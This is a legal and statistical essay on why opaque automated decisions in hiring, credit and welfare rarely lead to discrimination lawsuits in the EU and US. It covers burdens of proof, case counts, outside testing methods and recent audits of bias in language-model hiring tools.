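# Why opaque automated decisions rarely become discrimination lawsuits, and what would change that

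## What must a person prove to win a discrimination claim, and why does software make it harder?

Organisations increasingly use software to make decisions about people, or base those decisions largely on a software score. Employers use it to screen job applications, lenders to score borrowers, public authorities to pick benefit claimants for fraud checks, and ride-hailing and delivery platforms to assign work. The term "automated decision" covers both decisions a program makes alone and those a person makes by following its recommendation. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020) that the risk of discrimination is much the same in both cases, because people tend to follow advice that looks rational and may be glad to share the responsibility.

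Anti-discrimination law applies to automated decisions just as it applies to decisions by people. But lawsuits are rare, partly because of what a claimant has to prove.

Discrimination law forbids unfair treatment only when it is linked to certain traits, which lawyers call protected characteristics. The EU's directives, which member states must write into national law, cover six: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. All six apply in employment, but only sex and racial or ethnic origin apply in access to goods and services, including loans and insurance, as Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues explain in *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (2024). Many member states go further in their own statutes. In the United States, *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the main federal statute on job discrimination, covers race, color,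 religion, sex and national origin, and separate statutes cover age and disability. Neither the EU nor the US list includes poverty, so a tool that marks people down for being poor breaks these laws only if poverty is correlated with a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination, in EU law, means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. An employer that says in a job advertisement that it will not hire immigrants is a clear example. The American counterpart, disparate treatment, requires an intent to discriminate, while EU direct discrimination requires no moral wrongdoing and so reaches more cases, as Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023).

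The directives define indirect discrimination as an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify it objectively. The usual example is a minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits, which doesn't mention sex but excludes far more women than men. The employer's intent doesn't matter. The American counterpart is disparate impact, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as covering practices that are not meant to discriminate but in fact disproportionately harm minorities.

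Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, half from men and half from women. An outside vendor's tool scores them all and passes 30% of the men (1,500) and 20% of the women (1,000) to a recruiter. Everyone else gets the same short email. In the EU, this employer falls under Directive 2006/54/EC, which bans direct and indirect sex discrimination in recruitment, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Gender equality in the labour market*.

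The tool can disadvantage women even though it has no field for sex. The vendor built it from the files of people the employer had hired before, and it awards points for whatever those people had in common, which might be an unbroken career or a football club on the CV. These are proxies, data points that look neutral but correlate with a protected characteristic. In a real case from the 1980s, a British medical school selected students with a program trained on admission files from years when staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how the program reproduced that bias. A CV-screening tool that Amazon was developing penalised CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or an all-women's college. Amazon says it never used the tool.

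It is not always clear whether using a proxy counts as direct or indirect discrimination. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has treated pregnancy discrimination as direct sex discrimination because pregnancy and sex are inseparable. It took a different view of a lender that ran extra identity checks on customers born outside the EU, holding that country of birth is not inseparable from ethnic origin. Attendance at an all-women's college is hard to classify because it falls between these two cases. The label matters because an employer has fairly wide scope to justify indirect discrimination but can hardly ever justify direct discrimination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, expect direct discrimination to be rare in automated systems and indirect discrimination to be the main risk. That seems right for the invented employer, whose tool uses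 career gaps and hobbies.

A rejection email doesn't show that any one of the 4,000 women the tool rejected was discriminated against, since 3,500 men received it too. If the men and women in the pool were equally good and a fair tool would have passed 25% of each, 1,250 women would have gone through instead of 1,000, so women lost 250 places. The other 3,750 rejected women would have failed anyway, and no single rejection shows which group its recipient belongs to. The discrimination is visible only when the pass rates for men and women are compared, and only the deployer (the organisation that uses the system on people) has all 10,000 results. It may never have looked at them by sex. As Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, indirect discrimination can stay hidden from the organisation as well as from the victim.

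### The order of proof

A claimant initially has to establish only a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination. Under EU law, according to Wachter and colleagues, she must show that a particular harm has happened or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with what happens to others in a similar situation. The rejected woman can show the harm because she has the email. To show the other two elements, she would need to know how the other women and the men fared.

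EU law does not require statistics. Reasonable suspicion can be enough, and European judges have often relied on common sense, but that works only when the rule is known. Anyone can see that a minimum height of 1.70 metres will exclude more women than men. A claimant who doesn't know what the tool rewards can't make that kind of argument, so she still needs statistics.

Even with the numbers, she would face some uncertainty, because EU courts have set no fixed threshold for how large a gap must be. *Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years' service. 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, and the Court of Justice thought the gap too small. The Court also said that the best approach is to compare the proportions of men and of women who can and cannot satisfy a rule, but it has not followed this approach consistently.

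Wachter and colleagues describe two tests that judges have in effect applied. Demographic disparity exists when the protected group makes up a larger share of the people who lose out than of the people who benefit. Negative dominance, their term, exists when the group makes up more than half of those who lose out and less than half of those who benefit. At the invented employer, women are 4,000 of 7,500 rejected applicants (53%) and 1,000 of 2,500 successful ones (40%), so the tool shows both. Now suppose only 2,500 of the 10,000 applicants are women and the pass rates stay the same. Women are then 28% of the rejected and 18% of the successful, so the tool still shows demographic disparity but not negative dominance, even though each woman's chances are unchanged. The negative dominance test grew out of sex discrimination cases, where the two groups are about equal in size. Wachter and colleagues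 argue, convincingly, that it is the wrong test for minorities.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US federal guidelines of 1978, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The invented employer's ratio is 20/30, or 67%, which is below the threshold. The two rates in *Seymour-Smith* give 89%, which would have passed.

Once the prima facie case stands, the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. The employer can then show that the gap has nothing to do with sex, or justify it by showing a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. European case law also addresses how far a defendant's refusal to give information can help shift the burden.

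A Dutch case from 2014, which involved no AI, shows how a justification can succeed. The life insurer Dazure set premiums partly by postcode and asked the country's equality body, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination, whether this was lawful. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, the body reasoned that postcode is neutral on its face, but in the Netherlands it correlates with income, and income with having an immigrant background, so the practice put a protected group at a disadvantage. But the insurer had a legitimate aim in offering cheap cover with little paperwork, two academic experts confirmed that income predicts life expectancy, and the equality body found no equally practical alternative that avoided the effect. It concluded that the pricing was lawful. So a pattern like the invented employer's can start a case, but the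 employer can still win by showing that the tool serves the job and that no less discriminatory alternative would do it as well.

An employer that uses hiring software will probably defend it by arguing that the tool accurately predicts who will be a good employee. Weerts and colleagues worry that a court may accept this defence. If the vendor measured accuracy against biased past hiring decisions, a high score shows only that the tool copies the bias well. A claimant can't argue this without knowing how the vendor collected and labelled the data.

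American law follows a similar order but divides the burden of proof differently. Under Title VII, the claimant must show that a "particular employment practice" causes the disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact. In Europe, the defendant must address whether a better alternative exists as part of proving necessity, whereas an American claimant must prove that one exists, probably without ever having seen the tool she is challenging.

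Federal policy in the United States has also turned against this kind of claim. The *National Enforcement Plan* (2026) of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, accepts that Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 but says the agency will not start or continue any litigation that relies on it. On 9 June 2026, five days after the plan, the US Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose, and the claimant must name an equally effective alternative as part of her own case. This is much harder on claimants than the sequence in *Ricci*, where the alternative comes up only after the employer has met its burden. The statute itself has not changed,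 and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as the National Law Review noted in 2026. But without the federal agency, a rejected applicant will mostly have to find her own lawyer and evidence.

### What a victim can notice

People who discriminate often provide the evidence themselves. One employer advertised its refusal to hire immigrants, and a representative of a football club said he would not hire gay players. Most cases are less blatant, but an interviewer may still ask a woman about her plans for children or become visibly colder when a candidate walks in, and colleagues can see who gets promoted. Wachter and colleagues argue that European anti-discrimination law has implicitly relied on such signals to make people suspect discrimination and bring claims. Software doesn't make remarks or react visibly to a candidate, and it can sort people by combinations of traits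 that nobody would find suspicious even if they saw them.

This contrast can be overstated. Many human employers also reject people without comment, and Wachter and colleagues reason from case law and from how the systems work; they did not measure how often victims notice either kind of discrimination. Software also leaves better records than an interviewer's gut feeling does. The hypothetical employer has a score for every applicant, but the applicant no longer has the clue that might have led her to look for it.

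### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity means that the affected person cannot see that a system is being used, how it works, or how it treats other people, and these are quite different obstacles.

The most basic obstacle is not knowing that software was involved. The woman's rejection email doesn't mention a tool, so she may well assume a recruiter skimmed her CV. The problem is worse online, where a person can't notice a job advert that a website didn't show her.

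Even when an applicant knows about the tool and asks how it works, the deployer or vendor may refuse to tell her, citing trade secrets. A public authority may cite state secrets. Wachter and colleagues add that an organisation may also withhold information simply to avoid being sued. In these cases someone has the facts, and the dispute is over whether the claimant gets to see them.

A model can also be hard to interpret even for people who have complete access to it. The experts who built a system may not know how it will behave on new data. This is a particular problem for courts, because judges like to break a complicated arrangement into parts and test each one. A court in Hungary dealt with discrimination in public housing this way, examining each policy separately. A model that combines hundreds of inputs into one score has no such parts to test. A provision of Title VII, written well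 before modern machine learning, partly addresses this problem. If a claimant can show that the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. She must still show that the whole process causes the gap.

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and machine learning itself. It omits a fourth, not knowing that software was involved. This may matter most for lawsuits, because people who don't know about the software have no reason to ask for information about it. Technical illiteracy is also a barrier, but a claimant with money or a backer can hire an expert to overcome it.

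These obstacles block different parts of a claim. A spreadsheet with each applicant's sex and result would be enough to find the hypothetical employer's 30% and 20% figures, even if nobody understood the model. Understanding the model matters later, when the employer says that the tool measures something the job requires and the claimant wants to dispute it.

Data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people rights over the data organisations hold about them, including a right to see it. It also limits decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

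## How few cases are there, and where do potential claims drop out?

Nobody keeps a register of discrimination claims about automated decisions, so the available counts come from official questionnaires, press reports and researchers' collections of judgments. Each source misses cases that another includes, but all the counts are low.

### The cases on record

The widest official survey is the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (13 July 2026). It covers two of the EU's equality directives, one on racial and ethnic origin and one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation at work. All 27 member states, 11 equality bodies and 17 civil society organisations answered questionnaires the Commission sent out in mid-2025. Most governments had minimal practical experience of applying the directives to algorithms and almost no experience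 of testing them for bias. Almost none of the equality bodies felt equipped to assess whether an AI system complied with the law, though Finland's was a notable exception.

Only the Netherlands named cases that a court or an equality body had dealt with. The Commission cites a 2024 judgment of the District Court of Overijssel and the Dutch equality body's inquiry into how the tax authority handled childcare benefits.

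This list of rulings is incomplete. Finland's Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the finance company Svea Ekonomi, which had refused a man credit for online purchases. The company relied on a score that drew on statistics about sex, language, age and place of residence, without looking at his own finances. The score gave men fewer points than women, and native Finnish speakers fewer than native Swedish speakers. The tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds. In December 2020 a court in Bologna held that the delivery platform Deliveroo had indirectly discriminated against couriers through its ranking system. According to *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* in The European, another ruling treated the way Facebook distributes job adverts as sex discrimination, after campaign groups found that nine in ten people who saw adverts for mechanics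 were men. Meta, Facebook's owner, disagrees with the decision.

Even the Commission's Dutch entry omits the case of Robin Pocornie, a computer scientist who challenged facial recognition software that failed to detect her face because of her darker skin. EuroDIG's *AI & non-discrimination in digital spaces* (2025), the programme of a European forum on internet governance, credits her with establishing the first Dutch case law on algorithmic discrimination.

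Part of the gap arises because the Commission asked only about the two directives, which don't cover sex discrimination. That excluded the Facebook ruling and much of the Finnish one. The Bologna court applied one of the directives, but the Italian officials who filled in the questionnaire didn't name the case, perhaps because they had not heard of it. Even with all these cases included, the EU has only a handful of judgments that deal with both software and a protected characteristic.

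American lawsuits are also scarce. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story from June, numerous surveys have found that more than 80% of US employers and virtually all Fortune 500 companies use AI tools in hiring. Yet these tools have led to little litigation. In 2023, job applicants proposed a class action against the software vendor Workday, the first to target AI screening software broadly. The 80% figure counts employers, not decisions, so we can't use it to calculate a rate of claims per rejection, but such tools must by now have screened millions of applicants.

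### Stewart's 168 cases

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) has a much larger collection, but most of its cases are not about discrimination. Stewart assembled 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, about four-fifths of them American, to see whether people who challenge an algorithm do better when they can get evidence about it. Stewart reviewed about 800 results from legal databases, then added enforcement actions by US agencies and cases that journalists, academics and advocacy groups had documented. Each case had to involve a challenge, through legal or official channels, to an algorithm that played a material part in a decision against identifiable people or groups.

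Stewart then sorted the cases by how much evidence the challengers obtained. Full access meant that they had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant that they had only outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data. A case counted as won if it ended in a judgment or court order for the claimants, a regulator's formal finding, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Stewart's main table gives these counts:

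| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Pending | Won, of resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 45 of 51 (88%) |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 56 of 58 (97%) |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Challengers with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases. All six losses with full access were suits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The only win without access was in California, where public outcry and pressure from legislators ended mass lockouts from a benefits system.

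Stewart also recorded how well the organisation had explained its decision, but the quality of the explanation made no visible difference. Challengers with access won 92% to 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. Challengers lost all four cases in which they got a detailed explanation but no evidence.

Part of the gap between 101 of 109 and 1 of 11 comes from how Stewart built the dataset. For US agencies, Stewart collected consent decrees, large settlements and formal findings, which nearly always count as wins by definition. Agencies can also investigate, so their cases enter the table as wins with access. Stewart's separate breakdown by legal resources shows that government bodies had evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases.

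The definition of partial access causes a deeper problem. In borderline cases, Stewart coded access as partial if the claimants could make a specific, testable allegation, for example that a system penalises applicants over 50. If they alleged only that the system was biased, Stewart coded no access. A claimant could therefore count as having access because the case was strong, and strong cases are more likely to win anyway. Partial access accounts for 56 of the 101 wins.

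Stewart did all the coding. Recoding 50 cases two weeks later, Stewart gave the same answer on evidence access in 47, which shows consistency but not that another coder would have agreed. Some figures also conflict. Stewart's text describes three losing cases, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as having access, but the case list marks all three as having none. The list contains 13 losses without access, while the table reports 10.

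We can learn little about evidence from several of those 13. Three were claims by gig drivers who lost because their contracts required private arbitration. Two were complaints to a federal regulator that took no action, and one was a constitutional challenge to India's national identity scheme. The wins are just as mixed. They include suits over fingerprints and face scans, rent-fixing and hidden delivery fees. They also include Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool, for which the list records an internal audit but no legal claim.

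The biggest limitation, which Stewart acknowledges, is that the dataset contains only disputes that somebody pursued. Lawyers may turn down cases they can't prove, and claimants who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop out before a ruling. Stewart therefore treats the result as a diagnosis of where challenges fail and does not claim that access to evidence causes success. Even this diagnosis is uncertain, because 17 of the 28 cases without access were still pending. If eight of those end in wins and nine in losses, the success rate without access will rise from 9% to 32%. The data support the conclusion that people who got no evidence rarely won, but they can't show how many people with good claims never sued.

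### Where claims drop out

Claims drop out earliest when people don't know that software was involved. Experts cited by Reuters gave this and the complexity of suing over new technology as possible reasons for the scarcity of American suits over hiring tools. These early losses are also the hardest to measure, because they don't appear in complaint files or court records. Stewart identified lack of evidence as the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 cases and opacity, in the narrow sense of not knowing why a decision was made, in only 7%. But, as Stewart also points out, people who face complete opacity seldom get as far as a lawsuit, so any collection of lawsuits will understate this obstacle.

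Other people know about the software but see no sign of unequal treatment, a problem that the Commission notes in heavily personalised online environments.

People who suspect discrimination rarely report it. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has surveyed groups including Muslims, Jews, Roma, people of African descent and LGBTIQ people, and found that only 5% to 11% of those who experience discrimination report it to an institution. The most common reason is the belief that reporting will change nothing, which 30% of respondents gave in the 2021 Roma survey and 49% in the latest LGBTIQ survey. Many also don't know where to go. Only 39% of respondents to the agency's survey of ethnic minorities and immigrants had heard of at least one equality body in their country. In 2021, only 29% of this group knew of any organisation that supports victims. The agency found that this greater awareness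 had not substantially increased reporting, which suggests that distrust matters more than lack of awareness.

Very roughly, if all 250 women denied places by the invented employer's screening tool recognised what had happened and reported it at the survey rates, there would be between 13 and 28 reports. But none of them can tell from her rejection email that she is one of the 250. The survey rates are for people who felt they had experienced discrimination, so even 5% is probably too high for victims of hidden software.

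Those who go further need evidence for a prima facie case, but member states and equality bodies both told the Commission that victims have difficulty getting it. Without that evidence, a claim based on a suspicion about software can fail before the court considers whether there was discrimination. In *Saas v. Major Lindsey*, a 2024 employment case on Stewart's list, the claimant lost for lack of evidence that AI was involved, and Stewart describes the claim as speculative.

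The next obstacle is money. A study for the Commission on racial, ethnic and religious discrimination found that sanctions are often symbolic and close to the legal minimum, while litigation is expensive. Twelve member states reported legal aid among their recent improvements, but only two had waived court fees or set up accessible bodies for resolving disputes, and one had a fund to advance legal costs to victims. None had reduced court fees for discrimination cases.

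Lack of money makes the lack of evidence worse. Stewart found that public interest groups, unions and academics lacked evidence in 4 of 55 resolved cases, while claimants with private lawyers or no lawyer lacked it in 9 of 32. The numbers are small and come from the same single coder, but the pattern is plausible. In the United States, claimants can usually force a company to hand over documents only after they have sued, and a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings won't want to sue without some sign that the documents will help. Stewart's proposed right to probe the system before any lawsuit is meant to let claimants get evidence before they have to sue.

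A claim that reaches court can still end without a ruling on discrimination. The gig drivers on Stewart's list lost because of arbitration clauses, regardless of the merits of their complaints. In other cases the defendant settles. The claimant may be well paid, but no judge decides whether the system discriminated, and later claimants can't cite the result as precedent. Many cases are also slow, and 48 of the 168 were still pending, including most of those in which the claimants had no evidence.

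### Other explanations for the low numbers

Discrimination claims are rare even where no software is involved. Half of the respondents to the 2022 survey of ethnic minorities and immigrants said that they had felt discriminated against in the previous five years, but very few people in such surveys say they reported it. The two directives ban instructions to discriminate, as when a landlord tells an agent to turn away foreign tenants, but the Commission cites experts who found only 23 such cases between 2002 and 2025, and none in 12 member states. The experts suggest that victims prefer to sue over the resulting discrimination rather than the instruction. Similarly, rejected applicants may bring ordinary discrimination claims against employers without mentioning the software.

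This general reluctance probably explains much of the shortage of cases. But it affects people who have already noticed a problem, whereas opaque software also reduces the number who notice. Separating the two effects would require comparing claim rates for similar human and automated decisions, which neither the Commission nor Stewart has done.

Some systems may also discriminate less than the people they replaced, leaving fewer people with a claim. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on police data-analysis software in Hesse and Hamburg, accepted that automation can prevent discrimination as well as amplify it. While hardly anyone tests the systems, the lack of lawsuits can't show whether they discriminate less. The cases that do come to light may also be unusually easy to detect. Svea Ekonomi's scoring used sex and age openly, whereas a model that picks up the same patterns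 through proxies would be much harder to catch.

A tool can also improve on human recruiters and still discriminate. Suppose the invented employer's recruiters used to pass 30% of men and 15% of women. The tool passes 30% of men and 20% of women, which is an improvement but still below the four-fifths threshold.

In Europe, the number of discrimination cases also depends on how claimants frame their claims. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, notes that non-discrimination law and data protection law were for a long time the main legal basis for tackling algorithmic discrimination in Europe. Courts often decide on data protection or transparency grounds alone. When a court in The Hague ruled against the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI, it discussed the risk of bias but relied on the right to private life.

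Litigation over an algorithm may never address discrimination, even when an official body has warned of the risk. The French equality body warned that universities might discriminate against some applicants on the national admissions platform, Parcoursup, if they ranked them by secondary school, since schools with weaker reputations are mostly in disadvantaged areas. A student union asked three universities for their algorithms and source code, and the disputes went to France's highest administrative court and its Constitutional Council. Both upheld limits on access to this information, and neither raised the question of discrimination.

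In another case, a customer of the Dutch bank Bunq wanted to know why the bank had blocked his accounts after an automated check raised an alert. Such checks can shut out innocent people of particular nationalities or religions, but he asked only for information under data protection law. He lost because Bunq's employees, not its software, took the steps that followed the alert.

Claimants have good reason to choose data protection law, because they don't have to prove that a protected group did worse and a regulator may investigate for them. It may also be the only option when a system disadvantages people for something that discrimination law doesn't cover, such as a low income. Sometimes both kinds of law apply to the same system. Finland's data protection ombudsman also found Svea Ekonomi's upper age limit unlawful and ordered the company to change its practices. The handful of discrimination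 judgments therefore understates how often Europeans challenge automated decisions in court. But not every privacy case is about discrimination. In the Bunq case, nobody alleged that a protected group had fared worse.

Finally, some disputes are resolved privately. Stewart acknowledges that the dataset probably misses confidential arbitrations and informal deals with regulators, and it doesn't count settlements below $50,000 as wins. In *Braathens Regional Aviation* (2021), the EU Court of Justice held that national law may not let a defendant avoid a court finding on discrimination simply by agreeing to pay the compensation the claimant asked for. Parties can still settle before anyone sues, and nobody knows how often they do. But few defendants will pay unless a claimant has noticed the problem and found enough evidence to worry them, so private settlements can't account for the much larger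 number of people who never get that far.

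## Can discrimination be proved from outside, without seeing the model?

Anyone can apply for a job, so an outsider can test a hiring tool by sending it applications and recording the outcomes. They can also collect real applicants' results or look for relevant official statistics. With enough data, these methods can show that men and women fare differently, but they are weaker at showing why. The simplest test also misses discrimination through proxies, which is the kind Wachter and colleagues expect from software.

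### Matched applicants

In situation testing, testers send out pairs of applicants who differ in only one protected characteristic. To test a hiring tool, they submit two CVs with the same schooling and work history, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and note which gets an interview. According to the European Commission, 16 of the 27 member states allow such tests as proof of discrimination. Half of the equality bodies it surveyed use them, along with mystery shopping, to find patterns. In mystery shopping, an investigator poses as a client and makes a discriminatory request, such as asking a temping agency to send no foreign workers. This tests whether a person will comply, so it is of little use against a scoring tool.

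One pair can be powerful evidence against a landlord who tells a caller with a foreign name that the flat has gone, then offers it to someone else an hour later. It is weaker evidence against software. If a tool always gives the same CV the same score, a pair with different results proves that the name mattered for that CV, but it doesn't show how often this happens or which group the tool favours overall. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with pairs of CVs under typically White and typically Black names. The model treated the two differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. A tester who found just one such pair would have had nearly a one in three chance of drawing the wrong conclusion about which group the model favoured more often.

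Economists therefore send applications in bulk. Gao and colleagues modelled their work on two such experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of White names. Neither experiment required access to the employers' files.

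A test that changes only the name on a CV would, however, find nothing against the invented employer. Its tool works through proxies such as career breaks, and two CVs that differ only in the name show the same career, so they get the same score no matter how much worse real women do. Such a test detects only tools that react to the name, which is close to direct discrimination. To detect indirect discrimination, the tester has to send CVs that differ as real men's and women's CVs do, with career breaks and hobbies in realistic proportions. The employer can then object that the women's CVs were weaker, and the two sides then argue about whether a career break is relevant to the job.

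### How many applications a tester needs

If the tester does this properly, the natural measure of the result is the ratio of the two pass rates, here 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67, which is below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Courts and regulators like pass rates partly because they are simple. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* that pass rates also avoid a problem with measures of a tool's accuracy. An employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed, so nobody can check whether those rejections were correct.

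The ratio takes no account of sample size. If ten men and ten women apply and three men and two women get through, the ratio is 0.67, but one more successful woman would erase the gap. The standard formula for the number of applications needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no gap (a two-sided test), and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. For the invented employer, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 290 applications per group and 580 in all. They have to be independent, meaning 580 different CVs and not a few CVs sent many times.

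The number rises quickly as the gap narrows:

| Men's pass rate | Women's pass rate | Ratio | Applications needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 290 |
| 15% | 10% | 0.67 | 680 |
| 30% | 24% | 0.80 | 860 |
| 30% | 28% | 0.93 | 8,100 |

The second row is probably closer to what an outsider would face, because the tester can see only who was invited to an interview, not whom the tool passed to the recruiter. If the recruiter invites half of the people the tool passes, regardless of sex, the tester sees invitation rates of 15% and 10%. The ratio is unchanged, but the tester needs more than twice as many applications, and the employer can blame the gap on the recruiter.

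Detecting a gap is also easier than proving that it breaches the four-fifths rule. If 290 applications per group produced pass rates of 30% and 20%, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio would run from about 0.50 to 0.89. The tester could show that women did worse, but not that the ratio was below 0.80. An insider with all 10,000 real results could show both, because the gap there is more than eleven standard errors wide.

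Matched pairs can need far fewer applications, because only pairs in which the two applicants get different results are informative. Suppose a tool reacts to the name, passes 30% of men and 20% of women, and never prefers the woman. In 80 pairs, the tester would expect about eight in which only the man gets through. Six such pairs, with none the other way, would be enough to reject chance at the 5% level. Matched pairs therefore work for tools that react to the name, but detecting discrimination through proxies requires the larger test.

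The four-fifths rule may not stay in federal guidance. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The federal personnel office has already removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, as the law firm NT Lakis reported in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. If the EEOC withdraws them too, anyone could still calculate the ratio, and a gap that is unlikely to be chance would still be evidence, but claimants would no longer have a current EEOC text to cite for the 0.80 threshold.

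### What recent audits found

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of the recent audits. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for nearly every one of 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one. The researchers told each of 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. A second comparison, of men's and women's names, used 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models.

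GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of these results are not significant after correcting for testing multiple models. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender comparison favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap in either comparison.

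Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models with human values first overcorrected the older bias and then moved towards neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and only one model in their comparison predates the reversal. But large samples support their finding that the direction of bias varies from model to model. This matters for lawsuits because Title VII also protects White and male applicants, who would be the ones with a possible claim with several of these models.

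The gaps may also be too small to violate the four-fifths rule. A gap of 2.12 points brings the ratio of callback rates below 0.80 only if the favoured group's rate is under 10.6%. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, a gap of 3.2 points produced a ratio of about 0.67 because so few applicants received callbacks.

Earlier work on language models had mostly found the older pattern. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reviews several such studies and cites Wilson and Caliskan (2024) as confirming that the new systems reproduce many of the gender and race disparities of older hiring software. Wilson and Caliskan used a different set-up. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), they added 80 names signalling Black men, Black women, White men and White women to real CVs and had language models rank the CVs against real job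 descriptions. A model that ranks candidates may behave differently from one that answers yes or no, so neither result can be applied to a product that uses the same model in another way.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), a smaller audit of eight widely used AI platforms, used matched fictitious CVs and found racial and gender bias that depended on the context and on the combination of race and gender. A second experiment used CVs that didn't fit the role and CVs stuffed with keywords to test whether the platforms could assess candidates at all. Several models that looked relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. A tool that picks candidates at random will pass men and women at the same rate, so an audit that looks only at pass rates can fail to detect that a tool is useless. Evidence that a tool can't identify suitable candidates could help a claimant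 who has already shown a gap, because the employer could hardly justify the gap by saying that the tool finds good employees.

It would be hard to base a lawsuit on either audit alone, because both tested AI systems rather than any employer's decisions. A claimant would have to show that the employer used the same version of the model with similar instructions, and that it affected her application. Gao and colleagues mention the lawsuit against Workday as background, but job applicants filed it in 2023, before either audit existed.

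Campaign groups used outside testing before one discrimination ruling, on Facebook's job adverts. Facebook gives anyone who buys an advert a breakdown of its audience by sex, so the campaigners could see the outcome for the whole audience. No employer gives job applicants anything similar.

Credit is harder to test than hiring because lenders check a borrower's identity and credit history, which an invented person lacks. Testers would need real volunteers with closely matched finances. Much of the evidence on lending therefore comes from records. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study of credit markets by Fuster and others, in which machine learning made predictions more accurate but widened disparities between racial groups.

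### Data from real applicants

A union or campaign group can ask people who applied to the same employer to send in their results. A big advantage over invented CVs is that the applicants' career breaks and hobbies are real. If enough people take part, the data can reveal a gap caused entirely by proxies such as these.

The weakness is that people choose whether to take part, and those who feel badly treated are more likely to. Suppose a fair tool passes 25% of men and 25% of women. Men take part at the same rate whatever their result, but rejected women are twice as likely to send in their results as successful ones. The data will then contain 150 rejected women for every 25 successful ones, so the women's pass rate will look like 14% and the ratio of women's to men's pass rates will look like 0.57. That is worse than the invented employer's real ratio, even though this tool is fair. Collecting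 more data in the same way wouldn't help. An organiser can avoid the problem by signing people up before they apply and following all of them, but this takes time and money and has to start before anyone has a grievance.

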